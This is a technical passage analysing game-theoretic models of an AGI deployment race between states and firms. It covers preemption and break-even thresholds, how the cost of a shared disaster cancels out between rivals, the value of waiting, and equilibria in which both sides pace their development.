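The formula is identical to the break-even threshold with S = 0, so the nuclear and AGI cases differ only in what a state gets by waiting. Tan assumes that a state that waits survives in the nuclear case, but faces a rival that deploys in the AGI case. If a state could be sure that its rival would not deploy, waiting would be worth zero in the AGI race too, and D would deter it from deploying, as in the nuclear standoff. A nuclear power convinced that an attack was hours away, however, could not count on surviving if it waited. Cold War strategists worried that each side might strike because it feared the other was about to.

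A country with missile submarines can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, which gives its enemy a reason not to attack and makes waiting safer. Tan argues that AGI has no equivalent, because a state with an aligned AGI would dominate its rival so completely that the rival could not respond. If so, a state that waits has to rely on its rival's restraint instead of its own ability to retaliate.

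An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents the argument to policymakers. It describes Washington and Beijing as trapped in the suicide region because each considers guaranteed defeat worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Tan's model does not require so strong a claim, since its states race even though defeat by an aligned AGI does them no harm.

### From thresholds to dates

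The snapshot holds q fixed, but q and V both change over time. In the dated example, the prize V rises and the thresholds fall, and each deployment date is when V meets the threshold.

Let x stand for exp(0.1t), the factor by which the prize has grown after t years. Then V = 10x and q = 1 − 1/x, so qV = 10(x − 1). With I = 1 and S = 0, preemption occurs when 10(x − 1) = 1. This gives x = 1.1, and t = 10 ln 1.1 = 0.95 years. For break-even, the equation is

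10(x − 1) − D/x − 1 = 0

or, multiplying by x,

10x² − 11x − D = 0

With D = 100 the positive solution is x = 3.76, which the prize reaches after 13.2 years. The planner's equation is the same with 2D in place of D.

| Threshold | Prize in the snapshot | Date if D = 100 | q at that date | Date if D = 1,000 | q at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 2 | 0.95 years | 9% | 0.95 years | 9% |
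| Break-even | 102 | 13.2 years | 73% | 23.6 years | 91% |
| Planner's | 202 | 16.2 years | 80% | 26.9 years | 93% |

These dates follow from invented numbers and are not forecasts, but they show the effect of the cancellation. If the loss from a disaster were ten times as large, a state with no rival would wait at least another ten years before deploying, while a state at the preemption threshold would deploy on the same date as before. It would deploy within a year, with a 91% chance of disaster, and each state's expected loss would be 91.

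The prize in the example grows smoothly, but in Tan's model it also moves at random. If V stayed 30% below its path, preemption would come after 1.3 years and break-even after 14.8. If it stayed 30% above, they would come after 0.7 and 12.1 years. Ordinary swings in the value of AGI therefore affect the deployment date much less here than whether the states are racing.

If the prize V started at 100 instead of 10, preemption would come after about five weeks, with q at 1%. So a larger prize takes a state out of the suicide region if q is fixed, but it makes the outcome worse if the states choose the date, because they deploy before safety research has achieved much. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reports a similar result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even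 though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Faster safety research can bring deployment forward

Tan does not draw out one consequence of the preemption formula. With S = 0, the states deploy when qV = I, so the chance of alignment at that moment is

q = I/V

The safety-learning rate k does not appear in the expression I/V. A higher k makes q reach I/V sooner and changes the level of I/V only slightly, because V has had less time to grow.

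Suppose a breakthrough doubles k in the dated example from 0.1 to 0.2. Preemption then comes after 0.5 years instead of 0.95, and q at deployment is 9.5% instead of 9.1%. The states lose almost all of the breakthrough's benefit by racing. Halving k from 0.1 instead delays deployment to 1.75 years, when q is 8.4%. At 1.03 a year, the very fast rate suggested by Gan's calibration, the states would deploy after about five weeks, with q just under 10%.

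A state that waited until break-even would gain more from the same breakthrough. Doubling k would bring its deployment date forward from 13.2 to 8.5 years and raise q from 73% to 82%. It would deploy both sooner and more safely because it takes account of the loss from ruin, which the racing state ignores.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a comparable outcome in a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues, in which developers trade safety against performance. Years after a safety breakthrough, companies may deploy systems as risky as the ones they deployed before it, like drivers who go faster because they have better brakes.

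Safety research can still be useful in a race, because the result requires both states to be able to deploy from the first day and q to start at zero. Suppose that neither state will have a working AGI for ten years. By then the prize is far above the preemption threshold, so both want to deploy as soon as they can. The chance of alignment is then 63% with k at 0.1 and 86% with k at 0.2, so the faster research has its full effect. An earlier start helps for the same reason. If the states had already done ten years of useful safety research when the race began, the preemption threshold would be 1.6 and the prize 10. They would deploy at once, but with q already at 63%.

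This second case is probably closer to reality. The $60 trillion prize and $100 million deployment cost considered earlier would make V 600,000 times I. With k at 0.1 and q starting from zero, the states would deploy less than nine minutes after safety research began, with about one chance in 600,000 of success. No government would behave like that. In practice, the time it takes to build an AGI, which the basic model leaves out, is more likely to set the date.

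### Break-even is not the best date

Tan says the planner chooses the date that maximises the two states' joint payoff, but then solves a different problem by finding the prize at which that payoff is zero. A planner who deployed at that threshold would gain nothing over never deploying, and could get a safer AGI and a larger prize by waiting longer.

To find the best date, the planner maximises the discounted joint payoff:

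exp(−rt)(qV − 2(1 − q)D − I)

In the dated example, the prize grows at 10% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the prize's discounted value rises forever and the planner never deploys. Only a discount rate above 10% gives a finite date. At 15%, the best date is 24.7 years in, when q is 92%, compared with 16.2 years and 80% at the planner's threshold.

Random movements in the prize are another reason to wait, because the planner can see whether V rises before committing. If q stays fixed, option theory gives a simple rule, which is to multiply the break-even prize by β/(β − 1). Here β is the positive solution of

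½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

With growth of 5%, volatility of 30% and a discount rate of 10%, β is 1.44 and the multiplier is about 3.3. The planner in the snapshot would then wait for a prize of about 665 instead of 202, and a single state with no rival would wait for 336 instead of 102. Both figures leave out the further benefit of a rising q.

Tan's thresholds hold however the prize's value changes, but they determine only whether deploying is better than a given alternative at a given moment. The best time to deploy does depend on growth, volatility and the discount rate. Tan's comparison with the planner therefore understates how premature deployment is in the race, and the gap that matters for welfare is larger than the one between 0.95 and 16.2 years.

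Gan's comparison of completion times uses an optimum instead of a break-even point. In the baseline, three competing laboratories finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that sets a single share of computing power for research to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. Gan fitted the model to produce the 18 months, so only the 69 months is a finding. The joint payoff includes only the laboratories' own losses, and a planner who counted everyone's losses might go more slowly still.

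### The same calculation for two competing firms

Qi (2026) also solves for the release dates in a race, in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and is labelled "preliminary and incomplete". Two firms each decide when to release an AI model. The model's quality rises and its risk falls deterministically with development time. The firm that releases first gets a fixed share of the market and its rival gets the rest.

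In Qi's main example, quality after t units of time is 1 − exp(−t), the first firm to release gets 70% of the market, and the discount rate is 0.1. The harm to society is the square of the shortfall in quality. A firm with no rival would release at 2.40. The race brings the first release forward to 0.38, when quality is 32% of its maximum. The best release date for society is 2.64, when quality is 93% of its maximum. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios between these dates are meaningful.

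Harm does not affect the deployment date in Qi's model either, because it falls on the public and never enters the firms' payoffs. In Tan's model, each state suffers the disaster and the loss cancels out. Making Qi's firms pay for the harm they cause would change their decisions, whereas Tan's states already suffer the full loss and race anyway.

Qi's follower can still release after the leader, and does best by waiting until 2.40. Because coming second is worth something, the firms have less incentive to be first. We calculate that if the leader's share were 90% instead of 70%, the first release would come at 0.08, with quality at only 8%. That quality is close to the 9% alignment probability in the dated example, where the winner takes everything.

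Two of the earlier checks give similar results on Qi's example. Doubling the rate at which quality improves brings the first release forward from 0.38 to 0.22 but raises quality at release only from 32% to 36%. The break-even date for society, when the value of the two releases equals the harm, is 0.69. The best date is 2.64, so the break-even date is a poor guide to it in this model too.

Qi's conclusion that both firms release at 0.38 does not follow from the calculation. Qi cites as evidence the cluster of four frontier models that appeared in November 2025. At 0.38, a firm is indifferent between releasing first and waiting until 2.40 to release second, because either choice is worth 0.21 to it. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market and get 0.15 each, so each would do better by letting the other go first.

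## Checking that the threshold is an equilibrium

The preemption threshold is the point where the payoff from leading, L, equals the payoff from following, F. But a state that waits becomes a follower only if its rival deploys. If the rival also waits, both states keep their starting payoff of zero. Tan describes the race to deploy at an expected loss as a Nash equilibrium, which requires that neither state would gain by waiting, given its rival's strategy. Setting L equal to F does not establish this, because it assumes that the rival will deploy.

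### What waiting is worth

Let p be the probability that the rival deploys next if this state waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody ever deploys. When the winner takes everything, waiting has an expected cost of p(1 − q)D. Deploying is better than waiting if

qV − (1 − q)D − I > −p(1 − q)D

p > 1 − (qV − I)/((1 − q)D)

The fraction in the second line is the leader's advantage over the follower divided by the expected ruin cost. In the snapshot it is 14/50, or 0.28, so a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 72% likely to deploy. A state that thinks the odds are even should wait, because it loses 25 on average by waiting and 36 by deploying.

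If D is 1,000 instead of 100, the state should wait unless it is more than 97% sure that its rival will deploy. D cancels only when the state is certain that its rival will deploy (p = 1), so the size of the disaster matters a great deal to a state with any real doubt.

Fear of defeat makes a state less tolerant of suspicion. With a subjugation loss of 30, the follower in the snapshot expects to lose 65 instead of 50, and the critical probability falls from 72% to 55%.

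This test simplifies the race. It holds q and V fixed, although both usually rise while the states wait. It sets the value of a stalemate to zero, although a state that waits today can still deploy later. It leaves out the possibility that both deploy at once. Most importantly, it takes p as given, although the rival is making the same calculation about this state. A full solution has to derive p from the rival's calculation, which can raise p to one.

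### How a distant deployment brings the race forward

In the dated example, the leader's expected payoff becomes positive after 13.2 years. Even a state certain that its rival would never act would deploy at some point after that, because never deploying yields zero. This gives the reasoning in the previous section a starting point. If state A plans to deploy in year 15, state B plans to deploy just before that, A then plans to deploy slightly earlier still, and so on back to 0.95 years, when L equals F.

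If a state held back at any date after 0.95 years, its rival would deploy a moment later, so p is one. This backward induction supplies the step missing from Tan's comparison.

The table gives the payoffs at each date, using the invented numbers from the example with dates. The last column shows the result of the test above when each date is treated as a single decision.

| Years | L | F | Deploy if the rival's chance of deploying exceeds |
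|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −91 | −91 | 100% |
| 5 | −55 | −61 | 91% |
| 10 | −21 | −37 | 56% |
| 13.2 | 0 | −27 | 0% |

Each move to an earlier deployment date benefits the state that makes it, but together these moves turn a break-even venture into an expected loss of 91 for both states. If both states could wait until year 13.2, even the follower would lose only 27.

The argument also shows why a worse disaster need not help. If D were a million, a lone state would not break even for 58 years, yet the states would still deploy after 0.95 years. Their choice in the first year would depend on a deployment that neither would consider for half a century. The logic is valid, but it requires each government to be certain that its rival will reason the same way through all those years, and that the rival is certain of the same about it. In year 5, a state that put the chance of its rival deploying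 at 85% would do better to wait.

### If a state cannot move an instant earlier

The induction runs backwards in infinitely small steps. Suppose instead that the states take turns to decide, with a year between one state's turn and the other's. A state that passes up its turn then becomes a follower a year later, after another year of safety research. The disaster it risks by waiting is less likely than the one it risks by deploying now, so the ruin costs no longer cancel. Deploying now is better only if

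qV − I > D × (the rise in q before the rival's turn)

In the dated example, this changes the earliest date at which a state would deploy. The table gives that date and the alignment probability at that time.

| Time between turns | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 years, q = 9% | 0.95 years, q = 9% |
| One month | 1.6 years, q = 15% | 4.8 years, q = 38% |
| One year | 5.1 years, q = 40% | 13.0 years, q = 73% |

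A larger disaster now delays deployment, even though it harms both states equally. With a month between turns, raising D from 100 to 1,000 delays it by more than three years. These figures don't include discounting, which would delay deployment further because a later loss counts for less.

Tan's first proposition, that the size of the disaster does not affect the competitive threshold, therefore depends on continuous time. This matters because governments do not reconsider such a decision every second. The relevant interval, however, is the one between one state's last chance to act and the other's next chance. The time that deployment takes is irrelevant if a state can begin an hour before its rival. Two governments with finished systems and leaders on call might come close to the continuous case, but two that act only after long reviews would not.

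### Equal payoffs and the problem of moving together

The condition L = F comes from older work on the economics of technology adoption. Jennifer Reinganum studied firms that commit to adoption dates in advance, and found that they adopt at different times. Fudenberg and Tirole instead let two firms react to each other, which leads to equal payoffs.

That result does not extend to every market with more than two firms. Tan is right that the ruin cost cancels between any two players in a larger race, but it doesn't follow that the leader and all the followers get equal payoffs, or that the first deployment comes at the same threshold.

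Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, two firms can both wait and adopt together at the late date that suits them best. They can wait because each firm can respond to its rival. If one firm adopts a day before the agreed date, the other adopts a day later, so the early firm gains almost nothing. In Tan's game the follower can never respond, so moving a day early wins the whole prize.

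Whether an AGI race has a similar peaceful outcome therefore depends on what the leader could do with a short head start. If a six-month lead brings only six months of extra benefits, as in the earlier calculation with S = 0.49, neither state in the snapshot has a reason to deploy before the other. If the leader can use those months to disable its rival's programme, late joint deployment is no longer an equilibrium.

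A complete solution must also cover the case in which both states deploy at the same instant. Tan specifies no payoff for it. Fudenberg and Tirole treat an instant as the limit of ever shorter rounds, in each of which a player acts with some probability a. If M is the payoff to each player when both act together, and M is lower than F, the players are willing to randomise when

aM + (1 − a)L = F

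a = (L − F)/(L − M)

F appears on the right of the first line because competition to lead leaves each player with no more than a follower gets. In the "grab the dollar" game, L is 1, F is 0 and M is −1, so a is one half, as before. At the preemption threshold, L equals F, so a is zero. In the limit, each state has an even chance of leading and there is no chance that both deploy together. We therefore don't need a value for M if the race approaches the threshold smoothly from below.

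A race that starts above the threshold does. Suppose both states finish building their AGIs when the prize is already 30, as in the snapshot. If each AGI has an independent 50% chance of being aligned, two aligned systems split the prize, and one misaligned system is enough to cause the disaster, then

M = 0.25 × 15 − 0.75 × 100 − 1 = −72.25

This gives a = 14/36.25, or 0.39. The chance that both deploy together is a/(2 − a), or 24%, and the total chance of disaster rises from 50% to 56%. Each state expects to lose 50, the same as a follower, so competition eliminates the advantage of 14 that the leader would have had.

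### When nobody would ever deploy alone

The backward induction has to start from a date at which some state would deploy even if its rival never did. Such a date always exists in the dated example. The alignment probability approaches one and the prize grows without limit, so the expected gain from deploying eventually exceeds any finite loss from ruin.

Either quantity could have a ceiling. Some kinds of misalignment might escape every test that researchers can devise, and an economy can use only so much intellectual work. Suppose that q never rises above 0.9, V never rises above 200, and the cost of deployment is 1. The best payoff a lone state can ever expect is

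0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × D − 1 = 179 − 0.1D

This is negative if D is above 1,790. A state that expects its rival to wait forever should then do the same, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium. It is subgame perfect because it doesn't rely on a threat that either state would be reluctant to carry out. A shared disaster can therefore deter deployment if it is large enough compared with the best AGI that either state could ever build.

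The earlier estimate for the United States put the loss from extinction at about 57 times the value of the prize. At that ratio, ignoring the small cost of deployment, a lone state would deploy only if the alignment probability exceeded 57/58. The induction could therefore start only if safety research could eventually reduce the chance of misalignment below 1/58, or about 1.7%. For a government that takes the estimate seriously, how far safety research can reduce the risk matters more than the current risk.

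Mutual waiting and a rush to deploy are both equilibria when D is above 1,790. The rush is an equilibrium because, once leading is better than following, a state that is certain its rival is about to deploy gains by going first. The test for p shows how strongly a state can suspect that its rival will deploy and still prefer to wait. With q and V at their ceilings, a state would deploy if it put the chance of its rival deploying above about 10% when D is 2,000, or above 90% when D is 18,000.

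Restraint also becomes more fragile as AGI improves. With D at 2,000, a state facing the snapshot's prize and alignment probability would wait unless it was nearly 99% sure that its rival would deploy. By the time both quantities reach their ceilings, a suspicion of 11% is enough to set off the race. Safer systems make deployment more tempting, so each state needs more confidence in the other.

### How long a state without a rival would wait

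In the previous section, a state with no rival waited until the prize reached β/(β − 1) times its break-even level. That rule comes from the value of holding the right to deploy.

Keep q fixed and let G(V) be what that right is worth when the prize is V. The state earns nothing while it waits, so G must grow on average at the discount rate r. Otherwise the state would be better off deploying. When V follows geometric Brownian motion, the average growth of G comes from the trend in V and from its random movements, which gives

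½σ²V²G″ + μVG′ = rG

G′ is the slope of G and G″ is its curvature. The curvature matters because the state benefits from a rise in V more than it suffers from a fall of the same size. A power of V solves the equation. If G = cVᵝ, with c a constant, every term contains cVᵝ, and dividing by it leaves

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ = r

The equation has one positive and one negative solution. The positive one applies because the right to deploy a worthless AGI should be worth nothing.

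At the trigger, written V*, the state is indifferent between holding the right and using it, so G(V*) = qV* − K. Here K is the cost of deployment plus the expected ruin cost, I + (1 − q)D. The slopes of the two sides must also match, or the state could gain by moving the trigger slightly. The slope of G at V* is βG(V*)/V* and the slope of the deployment payoff is q. Therefore

βG(V*)/V* = q, so G(V*) = qV*/β

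qV*/β = qV* − K

V* = β/(β − 1) × K/q

K/q is the break-even threshold when the winner takes everything. With a discount rate of 5%, growth of 2% and volatility of 30%, β is 1.37 and the multiplier is 3.7. A lone state in the snapshot would then wait for a prize of 379, compared with 102 at break-even and 2 in a race. (The earlier figure of 336 assumed faster growth and a higher discount rate.)

At the snapshot's prize of 30, deploying is worth −36 to the lone state, while waiting, which keeps the right to deploy later, is worth 4.3. At the break-even prize of 102, deploying is worth zero and waiting is worth 23. The test for p treated a stalemate as worthless, so using these values of waiting improves it. If a state that gets past the present moment never faces its rival again, the critical probability rises from 72% to 74% in the snapshot and from zero to 32% at break-even. These are upper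 limits, because a rival that holds back today may still deploy next year.

The multiplier depends heavily on volatility and growth. Reducing volatility from 30% to 10% lowers the multiplier to 2 and the trigger to 204. Raising growth from 2% to 4.5%, just below the discount rate, increases the trigger to about 2,000. Growth this close to the discount rate can also stop a race between two firms. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, it leads them to invest together, as high volatility does.

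Tan leaves it to future research to price the option to wait, but argues that a rival reduces its value to almost nothing. This is correct in the continuous race. Starting from 30, the prize has only a 24% chance of ever reaching 379, so two states that trusted each other would probably never deploy. But if the prize came close to 379, each state would want to deploy just before the other, and the induction would again lead back to 2. A more volatile prize raises the lone state's trigger but does not change the preemption threshold.

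### Research races in which rivals hold back

Waiting can still have value when firms compete. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can each invest in a competing research project. The investment is irreversible, and under the patent system the winner takes everything. A project may fail, and the value of the patent changes at random.

Weeds found two kinds of equilibrium. In the leader-follower equilibrium, one firm invests strictly earlier than the other, and competition reduces the value of waiting, much as in Tan's race. In the symmetric equilibrium, both firms wait longer than a firm with no competitor would. Each holds back because its own investment would start a patent race, and they wait longer than they would if they cooperated. Tan mentions this result and repeats Weeds's comparison with marathon runners, who pace one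 another and delay the sprint.

The patent in Weeds's model and AGI in Tan's are both winner-takes-all prizes, so such a prize does not by itself produce a rush. The irreversible move differs between the two models. A firm that invests in Weeds's model has only started a project, and its rival can respond by starting one and still win, whereas a state that deploys AGI in Tan's model has already finished the race. Launching a government crash programme is closer to investing in Weeds's model, and switching on a finished system is closer to deploying in Tan's. Both could happen in the same race, with the two governments hesitating for years to begin and then rushing at the end.

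The consequences of failure differ too. If a rival's research project fails, the firm that waited can still win the patent and has saved the cost of investing, whereas a state that waited suffers the same disaster as its rival if the rival's AGI is misaligned.

Huisman and Kort's *Strategic Investment in Technological Innovations* (1998) considers second-mover advantage as well as preemption. According to Tan, its later version, a 2003 article, and Weeds both weigh the incentive to win a monopoly ahead of a rival against the incentive to avoid sinking money into a technology that fails. An AGI follower might have a second-mover advantage if it could copy the leader's safety methods and then deploy a better system, but only if the leader's AGI was aligned and left the follower free to act.

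### Why one-shot models give different answers

Several models of the AGI race leave out timing and treat restraint as a choice two sides make in a single round. Their results appear to contradict each other, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what happens if one side holds back.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI. It receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the other develops it with probability x < 1/2. If at least one accelerates, both lose c.

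If a country accelerates alone, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first and bears the shared loss c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c exceeds the gain, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. With the invented values A = 30, B = 0 and x = 0.2, the gain is 9, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium if c is above 9.

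If the rival accelerates, however, both countries lose c whatever this country does, and accelerating is better by 9 no matter how large c is. Abraham and colleagues' model therefore has the cancellation effect too. A country should accelerate if it thinks the probability that its rival will accelerate is above 1 − 9/c. This condition has the same form as the waiting test, which also divides the advantage of moving first by the shared loss.

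Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, when the players can still choose to cooperate. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the opponent accelerates by default and cannot be deterred, which amounts to assuming that p is one. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. This is evidence that states will develop AI quickly, but weaker evidence that they will deploy it quickly, since a state that builds an AGI as fast as it can may still hesitate to switch it on.

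A better defence of Tan's result is that deployment is final. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, and each country will accelerate in every later round once the other has accelerated. If both strategies have equal payoffs until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when c is above 0.9 instead of 9. The threshold is lower because a country that accelerates probably won't get AGI in that round, and it then faces a race in which the shared cost is certain. In Tan's model, deployment ends the game, so it can't be punished in this way.

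The repeated version also depends on how close AGI is. If the chance of arrival rises from 10% to 50% per round, c must be above 4.5. Abraham and colleagues add that careful development is easier to sustain if, before AGI arrives, it earns more than accelerated development, and that punishment works only if countries can detect acceleration.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion from payoffs closer to Tan's. If neither side builds a superintelligent AI, nothing happens. If one side builds, it either wins, or loses control of its AI and ruins both sides. Building alone has a negative expected payoff when the chance of ruin exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the ruin cost. Above that level the game is a "stag hunt", in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each will build if it expects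 the other to. With the snapshot's prize and ruin cost, that level is 30/130, or 23%. This is the break-even condition for a state that can deploy for free, written as a probability of ruin instead of a prize.

The post correctly emphasises that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. However, the severity of the loss does affect how much trust restraint requires, as the example with a subjugation loss showed.

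The post's game takes place at a single moment, so it doesn't test whether restraint would last. Suppose the chance of ruin is 50% today, which makes the game a stag hunt, but both states expect safety research to reduce it to 10% within twenty years. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and either state would deploy even if the other held back. If the states can time their moves finely enough, expecting that later race undermines restraint today, so restraint can break down while the game is still a stag hunt.

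Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. These firms compare leading with following, as the two states do, and they also race at an expected loss if the market is large enough. In an account of the work from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

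In their model, dividing the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed and increases the risk. The waiting test suggests another reason the number of firms matters. Suppose a firm has the snapshot's payoffs, and each rival independently has a 50% chance of deploying. With one rival, the firm should wait, since 50% is below the critical 72%. With two, the chance that at least one deploys is 75%, so the firm should deploy first. The Harris School of Public Policy account also describes the reverse effect, in which one firm's credible commitment to slow down leads its competitors to do the same.

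*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Repeated play therefore does not guarantee restraint, although it can support restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

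In Root's analysis, cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Accumulating risk weakens the cancellation effect. In Tan's model, a state that holds back while its rival deploys does not reduce the danger. But if each state's development adds to a common danger, a state that slows down makes itself somewhat safer even when its rival carries on.

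## Letting each state choose its speed

A state in Tan's model has one move, and if its rival makes that move first, it can do nothing in response. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each player sees what the other is doing and can speed up or slow down its own development at any moment. The players are two profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

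### How the race works

Each state chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A state that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety research can handle, and it rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. The states can therefore develop safely at speed g, but not at full speed.

The hazard rate h depends on the frontier, the capability of whichever state is further ahead. While the frontier is at or below the safety threshold, h is zero. Above the threshold, h either stays constant or rises with the frontier's distance above it. During a pause, systems that are already too advanced remain dangerous until safety research catches up. A disaster permanently ends both states' earnings.

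Until then, each state earns a flow payoff of

u = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β. In the main example, α = 2 and β = 1. A state that advances one unit alone then multiplies its earnings by 7.4 and cuts its rival's to 37% of what they were. If both advance one unit, each earns 2.7 times as much, so both gain from shared progress.

The racing strategy is to always develop at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the race stands. Tied states race below the safety threshold, move at speed g when they reach it, pause slightly above it, and race again far above it. A state that is behind races until it draws level, and a state that is ahead makes its best choice given that its rival is catching up. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort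 to develop the tools that pacing would need.

A rule such as "slow down when exactly on the threshold, and otherwise race" is ambiguous in continuous time. A state could obey it by staying on the threshold or by racing through, since it would spend no time at the only point where it must slow down. Fudenberg and Koh allow both paths. They define each firm's payoff from a pair of strategies as its payoff on the best path those strategies allow, and check that a single path is best for both firms.

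### The growth and the risk that racing adds

The values below are per unit of current earnings. If both states race from the safety threshold, their earnings grow at rate α − β. Each state discounts the future at rate r and loses everything at rate h, so with a constant hazard

racing value = 1/(r − (α − β) + h)

If both pace, their earnings grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard:

pacing value = 1/(r − g(α − β))

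Mutual racing is worth more than joint pacing if h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both states get from racing. Below this cutoff, permanent joint pacing fails because either state can gain by racing forever. A state that races forever sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same risk as in a mutual race. It also earns at least as much, because its rival cannot be more advanced than in a mutual race. It can therefore secure the value of a mutual race whatever its rival does.

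The second cutoff determines whether universal racing can last. Suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A state that is level with the rival or behind gains no safety by slowing down, because the rival pushes the frontier up just as fast, so the shared danger cancels, as in Tan's model. A state that is ahead sets the frontier, so if it has reached the safety threshold, it can remove the danger for a while by slowing to speed g. Slowing lowers the growth of its earnings by (1 − g)α and leaves the rival's speed unchanged, so it is worth doing if h exceeds (1 − g)α.

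Above this second cutoff, the racing strategy is not a Markov perfect equilibrium, because a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing down. Two tied racers might never reach a situation in which one of them is ahead, but such an equilibrium has to hold in every situation.

If the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace h with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the rising hazard does. In their main example, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the hazard rises by about 6.4 for every unit of distance above the threshold, so the effective hazard is 0.9. The actual hazard in a mutual race passes 0.9 after 0.28 units of time and reaches 3.2 after one unit, but the later danger has little effect on the value of racing because the discount rate is so high.

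### When racing and pacing are both equilibria

With these invented values, the cutoffs for the effective hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, universal racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint pacing from the threshold is not. Above 1, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium but universal racing is not. An effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs, so both are equilibria. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 to each state and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so mutual racing leaves each state with about 14% less than pacing would.

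A state cannot always escape the worse equilibrium alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to speed g, its rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins in, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to it, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. If the rival instead paces after drawing level, the same slowdown is worth 0.370, so whether the leader gains by slowing depends on what the rival does next.

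Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In this model, mutual restraint is rational only above the lower cutoff. Between the cutoffs, racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race.

However, a state risks little by slowing down if each state can see the other's speed immediately. If the two are tied and one slows down but sees its rival keep racing, it can speed up again at once, having lost almost nothing. In Tan's model, a state that slows down while its rival races loses the whole prize.

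The cancellation at a tie also depends on the assumption that only the frontier is dangerous. In Gan's model of rival companies, each laboratory's own development adds to the hazard. If the same were true of states, a tied state in the example would gain by slowing down alone whenever its contribution exceeded 1. In Gan's calibration, however, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

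### What a leader does

A leader that slows down loses its lead, so a larger lead makes restraint less attractive. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, a leader on the safety threshold should pace if its lead is below 0.29 and race forever if its lead is above that. At a lead of 0.29, the leader earns 2.4 times as much as its rival, which would need about 0.59 units of time to catch up.

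Whether the states pause also depends on how far safety lags behind the frontier. If they are tied above the threshold, the states following the pacing strategy pause only if safety can catch up within 0.12 units of time, about 11% of the average time to disaster in a race. If catching up takes longer, they race forever, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth while leaving them exposed to the same hazard. The pacing equilibrium therefore does little for states that have already let the frontier run far ahead of safety research.

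With a constant hazard, the leader's best choice is always to slow down at once or never. If the hazard rises with distance above the safety threshold, the leader may do better to race for a while and then pause. The danger is still low just above the threshold, so a short sprint raises the leader's earnings at little risk before its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with g = 0.9 and a hazard that rises by 4.8 per unit of distance. The leader, already above safety, races to a chosen distance and stops. Its rival catches up before safety does. Both then pause until safety reaches their level, and pace after that. The effective hazard in this example is just above the upper cutoff of 0.2, so a temporary sprint can occur even where universal racing is not an equilibrium.

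### Faster safety, patience and stronger rivalry

In Tan's race, the states deploy earlier when safety research speeds up, and so lose most of the benefit. In this model, faster safety research makes restraint easier, because the states can develop faster without danger and so have less to gain by racing. For example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so a constant hazard of 0.9 now rules out universal racing.

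But faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint. If the hazard rises in proportion to distance, a higher g also keeps the racing states closer to the threshold, where racing is less dangerous. With the example's values for α, β and r, universal racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by 4 or less per unit of distance.

A more patient state is also more inclined to restraint if the hazard grows during the race, because it gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. Lowering r from 3 to 2 in the main example raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, enough to rule out universal racing. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change either cutoff.

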